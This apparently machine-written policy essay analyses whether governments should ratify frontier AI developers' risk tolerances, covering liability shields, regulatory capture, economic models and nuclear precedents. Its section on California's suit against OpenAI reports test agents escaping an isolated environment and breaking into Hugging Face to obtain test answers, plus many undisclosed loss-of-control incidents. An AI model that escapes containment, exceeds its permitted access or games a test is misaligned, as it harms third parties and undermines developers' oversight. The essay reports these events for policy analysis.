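# Government Approval of AI Developers' Risk Levels: Liability Protection, Regulatory Capture and the Incentive to Reduce Risk

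## What it would mean for a government to approve a developer's level of risk

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The abilities that make these models useful could also help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, so a company that trains or releases such a model accepts some chance of catastrophe. A risk tolerance is the level of risk that a developer or government treats as acceptable. It may be expressed as a number, such as one chance in a million per year, or in words, such as "no unreasonable risk".

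Developers now choose their own risk tolerances, and some people want governments to ratify those choices. Ratification means formally approving either the risk tolerance a developer proposes or the method the developer uses to judge it. Supporters expect this to make developers answer to the public for a choice they now make in private. Critics worry about how a developer could later use the approval, especially in court.

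### How developers set the level now

A developer sets out its risk tolerance in a safety framework, a published document describing how it assesses catastrophic risks and will respond to them. In most frameworks, the company lists dangerous capabilities, defines a threshold for each, tests new models against the thresholds, and commits to applying certain safeguards once a model crosses one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a typical case. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches "High" capability in a field such as biology needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A group of OpenAI staff advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership decides. How much risk OpenAI accepts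 depends on how it interprets "sufficiently", because the framework doesn't define the word with a probability. Nobody outside the company has to agree with the decision.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three American states have passed laws about these documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first, and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten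 matters, including "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer".

The California act leaves the choice of threshold to the developer. A company may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its own framework, so a company with strict, specific commitments is more exposed to penalties than one with vague commitments. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) pointed to xAI as a company that complies by publishing a "barebones" framework in cursory, general terms, and saw no realistic way to require more under the act. Disputes under the act are therefore about whether a company followed its own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the act with its model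 GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rejected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies most of this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act requires somewhat more detail and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The office may write rules to implement the act and add reporting and publication requirements, but the act gives it no express power to reject a framework because the risk is too high.

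Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. This is the first such requirement in the country, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing on the statute, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Under the text that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the framework requirements, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer that followed a reckless framework. The developer also picks and pays the auditor, although it may not tie the payment to the result.

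Even a requirement for third-party evaluation has been hard to pass into law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how legislators in California and New York put this requirement into their bills and then took it out.

### Four things a government might do instead

A government could set the risk tolerance itself. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May and sent to committee, would move toward this by ordering the new state office to write minimum standards for frameworks "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to work out what that phrase means in practice, since it gives no numerical limit.

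Alternatively, a government could approve a risk figure that the developer proposes. A company might state in a filing that its next model adds at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an incident that kills more than 50 people, and an agency would accept the figure or send it back. None of the three state laws contains anything like this.

A government could also approve the method a developer uses to test its models, estimate risk from the results, and decide whether the estimate is low enough. The company would still produce the estimates itself. Approving the method suits a field in which models change every few months, but the agency would be approving estimates it had not yet seen.

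Finally, a government could license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to make the judgment. The Great American AI Act of 2026, a discussion draft in Congress, would create them at the federal level. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, large developers would retain a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that, and the IVO would assess whether the developer's efforts are adequate to address catastrophic risk. The Illinois auditor does not have to make that kind of substantive judgment. Bullock points out, however, that the draft leaves unclear what happens when an IVO finds the efforts inadequate.

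Strictly speaking, only the approval of a developer's number or method is ratification, though an IVO's favorable judgment may have much the same effect if the law attaches consequences to it. The choice among these arrangements matters in court because an approval addressed to one company, about its own model, looks far more like an official verdict that the company behaved properly than a standard the government writes for a whole industry.

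### Carelessness, compliance and the courts

Tort liability is the duty, enforced mainly by private lawsuits, to pay for harm one has wrongfully caused. Most tort claims allege negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Courts decide what care was reasonable by considering how likely the harm was, how severe it was likely to be, and how much it would have cost to prevent.

A risk tolerance limits how much total risk may remain, while a court deciding negligence considers each further precaution the company could have taken. Suppose a developer stays within the total risk a regulator approved but skips a $10 million precaution that would have cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The precaution would have avoided $50 million in expected harm, five times its cost, so skipping it looks careless even though the total risk was within the approved level.

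Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm whether or not it was careless. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting and, in a modified form, to sellers of defective products. Plaintiffs are now bringing product liability claims over AI. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, alongside several counts of negligence. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI has ten counts, including two of product liability and two of negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Government approval should matter less where liability is truly strict, because the defendant's care is not at issue.

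Breaking a safety statute usually hurts a defendant in a negligence case more than obeying it helps. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, many courts treat a breach as carelessness without further proof if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened and the victim belongs to the group it protects. (California treats the breach as a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut.) According to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of common-law rules, which courts often follow, the usual position is that compliance is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that the defendant should have done more. The reasoning is that safety rules tend to be minimums, written for ordinary cases and often some years old.

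The Institute's volume on product liability takes the same position on defects, but its commentary allows an exception. A court may occasionally treat compliance as decisive when the standard is recent, addresses the specific issue in the lawsuit, and was adopted by an expert body after a full and fair process. A regulator's approval of one developer's safeguards, given a few months before an accident, could fit that description well. Ratification might therefore protect a developer more than ordinary compliance does, even if the legislature said nothing about lawsuits.

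Legislatures can specify what legal effect approval has. The three state laws contain nearly identical clauses, under which their duties add to those in other law and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Other statutes could give approval any of the effects below, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Effect of approval | What happens to the lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The jury hears about the approval and weighs it with everything else. |
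| Rebuttable presumption | The court starts from the conclusion that the developer took care, and the plaintiff must overturn it with evidence. |
| Liability cap | The plaintiff can win, but damages stop at a fixed sum. |
| Full defense | The developer wins if it proves that it met the approved terms, even if a further precaution was cheap and obvious. |
| Preemption | Federal law displaces the state-law claim, and the court dismisses it, often before the plaintiff has obtained any internal documents. |

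A regulatory compliance defense defeats or weakens a claim because the defendant met the regulator's requirements. A safe harbor protects a firm from some liability if it meets stated conditions. This protection may be a presumption, a cap or a full defense.

The order is not exact. A $100 million cap would not affect a plaintiff with a $1 million injury, who would much rather face a cap than a presumption, but it would eliminate most of the compensation after a billion-dollar disaster. Preemption also varies in reach. The Great American AI Act would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It exempts laws of general applicability, which probably include ordinary negligence law, so most lawsuits could still proceed.

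### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, gives an idea of what liability does without government approval. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

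California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and listed what OpenAI had done since July, including strengthening safeguards and publishing technical reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

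The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It does not plead negligence. It wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The penalties would be large for OpenAI only if a court counted a very large number of violations. The court orders could matter more, since they would let a judge decide after the fact which safeguards are adequate.

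General law of this kind also covers events that the new frontier laws may not. Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring. The state says that the investigation also led OpenAI to acknowledge more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that the company had publicly disclosed 27.

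Suppose a regulator had approved OpenAI's testing safeguards in June. On the nuisance claim, the approval would at least be evidence that the safeguards were reasonable. Any further effect could depend on the wording of the approving statute. California's Civil Code provides that nothing done under the express authority of a statute can be a nuisance, although courts read the provision narrowly. The California Supreme Court also held in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct the legislature has specifically permitted. If the approving statute declared approved safeguards lawful, OpenAI could try to use both rules, and the approval could decide the case. If the statute contained a clause preserving existing remedies, like the one in Senate Bill 53, both arguments would be much weaker, and the approval could barely affect the outcome.

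Approval would protect OpenAI less against the claim that it misled the public, since a company can describe approved safeguards dishonestly. It would also leave open whether the safeguards in operation in July matched the ones the regulator had approved, and what the regulator knew when it approved them. An approval based on 27 incidents would deserve little weight if the company knew of 80. The state could still raise both questions if approval created a presumption or a full defense, but under preemption it might never obtain the documents to do so.

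### Four propositions to test

For decades, governments in other industries have approved firms' risk levels, or firms' own estimates of risk, and AI legislation has begun to take up the idea. Those cases are relevant to four propositions.

1. Approval protects firms in court. The evidence for this would be judges dismissing claims, or juries rejecting them, because a regulator had signed off. Plaintiffs who won in spite of an approval would count against it.
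2. Firms shape the levels that regulators approve. Regulatory capture is the steering of a regulator's decisions toward the interests of the firms it regulates and away from the public's. It needs no bribery. A developer knows its models better than any agency does, and when the developer also proposes the number, the agency starts from the developer's figure. Capture would show up in approved levels that match what firms were already doing, or in approvals that rest on data no outsider checked.
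3. Firms stop reducing risk once they reach the approved level. This is the ceiling effect. Negligence law gives a company a reason to take the next cheap precaution, and a full defense would remove that reason. Firms that sit just inside their limits would support the proposition, and firms that go on improving well past them would count against it.
4. Publicly approved numbers make developers more accountable. On this view the present arrangement is the lenient one, because a developer that promises to minimize risk "sufficiently" has promised almost nothing that a court could measure, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late for the victims. An approved number gives regulators something to enforce before anyone is hurt. It could help plaintiffs too: where the law makes the number binding, a developer that exceeds it may have broken a safety rule, and the doctrine of negligence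 per se could then do much of the work of proving carelessness.

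## The economics of advance approval combined with liability after harm

A government can make companies more careful by regulating them before anything goes wrong, or by making them pay for the harm they cause. Economists have compared these approaches since the 1970s. Most of their models predate frontier AI, but they show when a firm stops spending on safety and how that changes if a regulator's approval also protects it from lawsuits.

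### When regulation works better than lawsuits

In the standard account, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives the example of someone cutting down a backyard tree, who knows far better than any agency how likely it is to hit the neighbor's garage. It makes sense to leave the precautions to that person and hold them liable if they get it wrong. An agency may know more when judging the risk takes medical or ecological expertise. Liability also deters less when a firm's assets are small next to the harm, since a company worth $1 billion loses the same amount in a $2 billion accident as in a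 $20 billion one. It deters less, too, when victims don't sue, perhaps because the harm is hard to trace, appears years later, or is too small for each victim to justify a suit. But liability is cheaper to administer, because courts act only after an accident, while an agency has to check on firms all the time.

For frontier AI, some of these considerations favor liability and others favor advance approval. Developers know their own models best, but a government may know more about who is trying to build a biological weapon. The harm could exceed any developer's assets, and victims might struggle to prove that a model made an attack possible. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so supervising them should cost little compared with the potential harm.

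### A worked example

Shavell's model reduces the firm's decision to one expression. The firm chooses its safety spending, x, to make its expected cost as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

A firm that spends x on safety has a probability p(x) of causing an accident, which falls as x rises. An accident does harm h, so the expected cost to society is x + p(x) × h. The firm's own expected cost is x plus the damages it expects to pay, which depend on the chance q that victims sue and are limited by the value y of its assets. The two costs are equal only if victims always sue and the firm can pay in full. Otherwise the firm ignores part of the harm and tends to spend too little on safety.

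Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause $10 billion of harm, and it can choose among four levels of safety spending. Liability is strict, so the developer pays for an accident however careful it was. The figures are invented.

| Safety spending | Accident probability | Total social cost, and cost to a fully liable developer | Cost to a developer worth $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
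| $0 | 3% | $300 million | $75 million |
| $20 million | 2% | $220 million | $70 million |
| $50 million | 1% | $150 million | $75 million |
| $120 million | 0.5% | $170 million | $132.5 million |

Society does best if the developer spends $50 million. Raising spending from $20 million to $50 million costs $30 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. Raising it further to $120 million costs another $70 million and prevents only $50 million more. A developer that can pay the full $10 billion faces these same costs, so it spends $50 million without a regulator telling it to.

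A developer worth $2.5 billion can lose at most $2.5 billion. Cutting its risk from 2% to 1% would save it $25 million in expected damages but cost $30 million, so it stays at 2% and spends only $20 million. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what a court might order. A binding 1% limit would make the developer spend $50 million whatever it is worth, and would reduce the total cost to society from $220 million to $150 million.

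With these figures, lawsuits alone make a developer choose a 1% risk only if it has more than $3 billion at stake. With less than $2 billion at stake, it spends nothing. A rich developer that expects victims to sue only a quarter of the time behaves like the one worth $2.5 billion.

### Why using both can beat either alone

The 1% limit makes lawsuits unnecessary in this example because the regulator knows the right level. In Shavell's model, the regulator lacks this knowledge. Firms differ in how much harm they could cause, and each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the overall distribution, so it sets one standard for all of them. The standard suits the average firm, so it is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. If firms also face lawsuits, the more dangerous ones go beyond the standard to avoid paying damages, and the regulator can set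 it lower.

Shavell illustrates this with firms that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Under regulation alone, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. Adding liability lowers the best standard to $70 if firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit. The standard then constrains only firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because lawsuits already make the others spend more. If firms have $60,000 in assets and face a 50% chance of suit, lawsuits are too weak to add anything, and the best standard is again $86.12.

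Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objected that this result depends on courts never correcting a persistent error. If victims sue only half the time, for example, courts could double the damages to compensate. Schmitz showed that if courts make this correction and all firms have the same assets, combining regulation and liability is never better than using the more effective one alone. The combination can still be better if some firms are rich and enough others are poor, because regulation then controls the poor firms while liability leads the rich ones to take more care than regulation requires.

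The worked example gives a similar result when a regulator falls behind the technology. Let the cost of reaching 0.5% fall from $120 million to $70 million. The best choice is now 0.5%, at a total cost of $120 million, but the regulator keeps its limit at 1%. Take two developers, one able to pay $10 billion and the other worth $2.5 billion:

| Policy | Developer that can pay in full | Developer worth $2.5 billion | Combined social cost |
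|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits alone | 0.5% | 2% | $340 million |
| 1% limit alone | 1% | 1% | $300 million |
| Both | 0.5% | 1% | $270 million |

Schmitz notes, however, that if a regulator could set a different standard for each firm according to its wealth, it would hold the poor firms to a standard and rely on the courts for the rich ones. Ratification works company by company, so it would allow this tailoring, but the regulator would get much of the information it needs from the company asking for approval.

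Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that any firms are too poor to pay full damages. In their model of negligence, a firm can't predict how much care a court will require. As they explained in a 1987 working paper, more care helps the firm by making an accident less likely and by raising the chance that a court will find it careful enough. If the court's standard is nearly certain, a little more care greatly raises that chance, and the firm may take too much care. If the standard could be almost anything, a little more care hardly changes the chance, and the firm takes too little.

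A minimum safety standard raises a firm's level of care, which helps if the firm was taking too little care and makes matters worse if it was already taking too much. The best minimum is below the ideal level of care, because the remaining fear of a lawsuit leads the firm to make up the difference. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needed one more assumption, which they considered mild.

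This model fits one feature of AI well. Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering as their example of a technology so new that nobody knows what courts will require, and frontier AI is in a similar position. Their other assumptions fit AI less well: no firm goes bankrupt, the regulator sets and enforces its standard without error, and meeting the standard is not a complete defense in court.

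Another reason to combine advance approval with liability is that money can't fully compensate for death or serious injury, so even a solvent firm may pay less than the harm it causes. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* makes this argument for cases where potential victims can reduce their own exposure. Bystanders to an AI catastrophe mostly couldn't do so, so only part of the argument applies to them.

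### How a liability shield creates a ceiling

Now suppose the regulator ratifies a risk tolerance of 2%, and a statute gives any developer that meets it a full defense. At the original prices, the developer's cost is:

- x, if the accident probability is 2% or lower
- x + p(x) × $10 billion, if the probability is higher

The first $20 million of safety spending saves the developer $300 million in expected damages. The next $30 million would save the developer nothing, although it would spare the public $100 million of expected harm. The developer therefore stops reducing the risk at 2%. The total cost to society is $220 million instead of $150 million, and the victims bear the remaining $200 million of expected harm.

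In this example, the shield causes the ceiling effect. Without a shield, the same 2% limit would change nothing for a developer that can pay damages, since it would spend the $50 million anyway. The low standards in Shavell's model are likewise safe because victims can still sue firms that meet them. If a legislature made meeting such a standard a full defense, it would remove the lawsuits that made the low standard tolerable.

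Choosing a better approved level avoids the loss only until safety gets cheaper. With an approved level of 1%, the shielded developer spends $50 million, which is the right amount at the original prices. Then the cost of reaching 0.5% falls to $70 million. A fully liable developer would spend the extra $20 million to avoid $50 million in expected damages. The shielded developer has no damages to avoid, so it stays at 1%. If the approved level were 2%, the unnecessary cost to society would grow from $70 million to $100 million. The regulator would have to lower the approved level every time safety got cheaper, unless the law imposed a separate duty to keep reducing risk.

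Weaker forms of protection weaken the incentive to reduce risk less. If approval creates only a rebuttable presumption, victims might still win 40% of their cases against an approved developer. At the original prices, cutting the risk from 2% to 1% would then save the developer $40 million in expected damages for $30 million, so it would still do so. It would stop at 2% only if the victims' chance of winning fell below 30%, or if damages were capped below $3 billion.

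A firm can also stop reducing risk at the approved limit without a liability shield. The developer worth $2.5 billion obeys a 1% limit, but it won't pay $20 million for the cheaper route to 0.5%, which would save it only $12.5 million in expected damages. Finding firms just inside their limits is therefore weak evidence that legal protection made them stop there. The evidence would be stronger if firms with plenty of assets stopped at the limit when they had a shield and reduced risk further when they didn't.

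*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. A fully liable developer gains from any risk-reducing measure that costs less than it saves in damages, while a developer protected from liability gains only from the measures needed to qualify for that protection.

### The case for making compliance a defense

A liability defense can also increase safety if the approved risk level is strict enough. The government could offer the developer worth $2.5 billion a full defense at an accident probability of 1%, with no obligation to accept. At the original prices, the developer's best option without the defense costs $70 million, including expected damages. With the defense it pays $50 million, so it accepts, and the accident probability falls from 2% to 1%. Even the rich developer would spend $120 million to earn a defense at 0.5%, because its best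 alternative costs $150 million. That is more safety than is worth buying in this example, but it shows that a defense can lead firms to reduce risk further as well as let them stop. A legislature that lacks the votes for a binding limit might get a similar result by offering a defense.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi has made the best-known case for a compliance defense, with medicines as the main example. In *Deterring Inefficient Pharmaceutical Litigation*, Viscusi, Rowland and colleagues (1994) argued that the need for lawsuits depends on how strict regulation is. If an agency makes firms take all the precautions worth taking, they argued, further liability can only make firms too cautious or raise their costs, so lawsuits should serve to punish firms that break the agency's rules. The article concluded that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United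 States, does make firms take all worthwhile precautions.

Philipson, Sun and Goldman argued that where the FDA's requirements already determine how much a firm spends on safety, damages raise the price of medical products without making them safer, so fewer patients get them. They would still allow lawsuits for fraud.

The price argument is weaker for AI because many of the likely victims are not customers. Suppose a release is worth $80 million to the developer and its customers together, before safety costs. With a 1% tolerance and a shield, the developer spends $50 million on safety and still finds the release worthwhile. But the release also causes $100 million of expected harm to other people, so society is $70 million worse off. A fully liable developer would cancel it. Liability affects both whether a company goes ahead and how carefully it does so, and a shield removes both incentives.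 Schmitz's model can't capture this because it assumes that the risky activity is always worthwhile for the firm.

Another reason for a compliance defense is that juries judge risk badly. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, gives a range of evidence:

- State judges, asked to advise a drug company, chose between an old drug with a known 1 in 100,000 risk of death and a new one with a best estimate of 1 in 150,000 but more uncertainty. A majority, 57%, preferred to market the old drug, even though it was more dangerous on average.
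- Jurors who considered a railroad's decision before an accident favored taking the risk. Jurors who considered it after an accident called it reckless and awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish.
- Mock jurors punished a company for weighing costs against benefits, even though it had used the federal safety regulator's own procedure and the regulator's own value for a human life.

The last experiment is directly relevant to numerical risk tolerances. If a developer states in writing that it accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing thousands of people, plaintiffs can use that statement as strong evidence against it. Fear of this may be one reason safety frameworks use words like "sufficiently" instead of numbers. Getting developers to state a number could require giving them some legal protection.

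Viscusi also doubts that liability deters as predictably as the worked example implies. One comparison found no significant difference in chemical accidents, accidental deaths or several other measures between states that allow punitive damages and states that don't. Viscusi and Michael Moore found that moderate liability costs went with more spending on product research, while very high costs went with less. If firms respond to lawsuits this unevenly, a liability shield would remove less deterrence than the example suggests.

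Still, the case for the defense depends on the agency having already secured enough safety. The FDA can refuse to let a company sell a medicine. The three state AI laws give no agency a comparable express power, so a defense based on compliance with them would fail Viscusi's test. Viscusi also writes that firms should keep improving their products as safety becomes cheaper, but a full defense at a fixed level removes the financial reason to do so.

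### Why firms would try to influence the approved number

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic economic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries often get the regulation they want because a few firms each have a lot to gain from a favorable rule and can afford to lobby for it. The cost is spread across a large public, and each person loses too little to bother finding out about it.

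In the worked example at its original prices, approving a risk level of 2% instead of 1% saves a shielded developer $30 million and adds $100 million to the expected harm. Spread over 100 million people, that harm is a dollar each, so hardly anyone will go to a hearing to oppose the higher level, while the developer will pay lobbyists to get it approved.

The shield creates this $30 million incentive. Without the shield, a developer that can pay all damages would spend $50 million under either a 1% or a 2% limit, so it would have no reason to prefer the looser one. The developer worth $2.5 billion would save only $5 million under the looser limit. The shield itself is also worth lobbying for, because at a 2% limit it cuts the richer developer's expected cost from $150 million to $20 million.

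Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, asked whether the body that inspects a firm in advance should also investigate it after an accident. In their model, a firm can be careful or careless. If no accident happens, it earns a reward, which can represent a good reputation or gentler regulation in future. An inspector who finds carelessness can take the reward away, so a careless firm has a reason to bribe the inspector to keep quiet. Bribes include cash, campaign contributions and promises of future jobs. The government can prevent bribery by paying inspectors enough to make honesty worthwhile, but that costs public money.

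The result depends on large bribes being disproportionately hard to hide. If one body both inspects firms and investigates accidents, a firm can offer it a modest bribe, paid whatever happens. An independent investigator might uncover the deal after an accident, so the firm can usefully pay the inspector only if the deal isn't uncovered. Each payment then has to be larger, and more of it is wasted.

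Suppose an inspector's silence is worth $10 million to the firm, and a $10 million bribe is worth $8 million to the inspector after the cost of hiding it. Now suppose an independent investigator would expose the deal 20% of the time. The firm would pay only in the other 80% of cases, so it could offer $12.5 million for the same average payment. If that larger bribe is worth only $9.4 million to the inspector, its average value is about $7.5 million. The government could then keep the inspector honest for $7.5 million instead of $8 million.

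Hiriart and colleagues assume that a firm has nothing left to seize after an accident, so investigating the accident doesn't directly deter carelessness. In their model, the government investigates only because the threat of exposure makes the inspector who checks the firm beforehand harder to bribe. For AI, this means a lawsuit against a bankrupt developer could still be useful, because it might reveal how the regulator came to approve the developer's risk level. That check would be lost if courts dismissed such lawsuits early because of preemption. A full defense would also weaken it if the court could ask only whether the developer had met the approved terms.

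Canada once made the kind of change the model supports. Its Department of Transport set aviation safety rules, ran airports and investigated crashes until concern about its independence led the government to create a separate safety board. The US Department of Energy did the opposite, merging its offices for safety guidance and safety oversight, and Hiriart and colleagues doubted that this was wise.

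In the model, capture is a deal between people who both know the truth. An AI regulator might instead approve an inaccurate risk estimate in good faith, because it relied on tests the developer had designed and run. Paying officials more wouldn't fix that. An independent court would help if it could force the developer to hand over its internal estimates, though only after something had gone wrong. Separating approval from later investigation also becomes less attractive if the firm can buy off the later investigator, because the government then has to pay both bodies to stay honest. In the main version of the model, advance inspection and later investigation reinforce each other when inspections often miss carelessness. That result does suit AI, because tests of AI models are likely to miss a good deal.

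### Harms too large to pay for and risks nobody can measure

Weil argues that the largest harms AI could cause far exceed what a developer's assets would sell for. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. A developer with $500 billion in assets could pay only about 3% of a loss that size. Like the developer worth $2.5 billion, every developer would have too little to pay for such a disaster, so a binding limit can reduce risks that the threat of lawsuits can't.

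A shield therefore removes little deterrence against the worst outcomes, because liability provided little to begin with. It weakens deterrence more where a developer could pay for the harm, as one probably could for something like the July attack on Hugging Face. Weil points out that precautions such as better containment and monitoring make both these smaller accidents and catastrophes less likely, so a shield that weakens the incentive to prevent the smaller accidents may also raise the risk of a catastrophe.

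Weil's main remedy is mandatory insurance. Another is for courts to respond to near misses with punitive damages high enough to reflect the catastrophe that almost happened. That would let courts act while the developer could still pay, but a judge would have to estimate how close the catastrophe had been.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would limit the liability shield to tort claims over customers' misuse of a developer's models. Developers would get this protection by opting into certification by a private body. Ball prefers several competing certifiers to one central regulator, partly for political reasons. Weil replies that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Competition among certifiers could therefore lead to the regulatory capture Stigler described, even without lobbying.

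The worked example also depends on someone being able to tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes AI risk as a case of Knightian uncertainty, in which outcomes can't be given reliable odds. A shield makes errors in the estimate more dangerous. Suppose that spending $25 million on doing well in the regulator's tests would lower the estimated risk to 1% but leave the real risk at 2%. A shielded developer with a 1% tolerance would choose that over spending $50 million to make the model safer. A fully liable developer pays for the accidents that happen, so it has a strong reason to find out whether the estimate is wrong.

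Full liability doesn't help, however, if the developer is sincerely overconfident. Suppose a developer can pay the whole $10 billion but believes that every probability in the table is ten times too high. It expects to pay $30 million in damages if it spends nothing, and $40 million in total if it spends $20 million. It therefore spends nothing, and the real risk stays at 3%. Shavell extended the model to firms that underestimate their own risk and found that this strengthens the case for regulation. But he assumed that the regulator knew the part of the risk that the firms had misjudged, and an AI regulator that took its estimates from the developer would share the developer's mistake.

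## Nuclear power: radiation limits and numerical safety goals

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a government stating in numbers how much risk of catastrophe it will accept. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, enforces dose limits, which cap the radiation a plant may give its workers and neighbors. Judges have used these limits to decide whether an operator was at fault. In 1986 the NRC also adopted safety goals for how small the risk from reactor accidents should be. It can't fine an operator for missing a goal, but it has used the goals to decide when to stop demanding improvements.

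### The 1986 safety goals

Federal law has required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear plants since 1954 without defining the term. For two decades, regulators judged plants safe enough without estimating the remaining risk, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025. They had no method for estimating it until a 1975 study provided one. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission and an NRC inquiry told the agency to explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be.

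The NRC's advisory committee drafted trial goals in 1980. For each risk, it proposed a level above which a plant would be unacceptable and a lower level to aim for. Operators would also have had to make further improvements that cost no more than a tentative limit of $1 million per delayed cancer death avoided and $5 million per early death avoided.

The policy of 1986 was simpler. It has one numerical goal for each of two risks, which a later NRC policy paper sets out:

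- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of dying from cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

At the death rates of the time, these came to about 5 in 10 million per year for prompt death and 2 in a million per year for cancer. Many in the industry had asked unsuccessfully for 1%, which would have been ten times looser. Even so, existing plants had to do little to meet the goals. When the NRC examined five plants in detail in 1990, it estimated that the risks from accidents starting inside the plant were below both goals at all five.

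The number of deaths in an accident depends on the weather, the evacuation and how much radiation escapes, all of which are hard to predict. The NRC therefore also uses a simpler target, which is to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. Operators estimate this chance by adding up the frequencies of all the chains of failures that could lead to core damage. For example, a plant might lose outside power once in 20 years, its emergency generators might all fail one time in 1,000, and crews might fail one time in five to restore power before the batteries run down. That chain would have a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, a tenth of the target. A hundred reactors that only just met the target would produce one damaged core per century on average.

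### When the NRC may order an improvement

The safety goals matter mainly because of the backfit rule, which limits the NRC's power to impose new requirements on plants it has already licensed. Leaving aside changes that merely bring a plant into line with existing rules, the agency works through these steps:

1. The staff ask whether the public needs the change for adequate protection. If so, the NRC must order it whatever it costs.
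2. If not, and the change would apply to a whole class of plants, the staff estimate how much it would reduce the yearly chance of core damage. Under the NRC's regulatory analysis guidelines, a reduction of more than 1 in 10,000 gets priority. One between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 goes to a manager, who decides whether to continue. A smaller one normally ends the matter, although the guidelines make some allowance for accidents in which the containment building might fail too.
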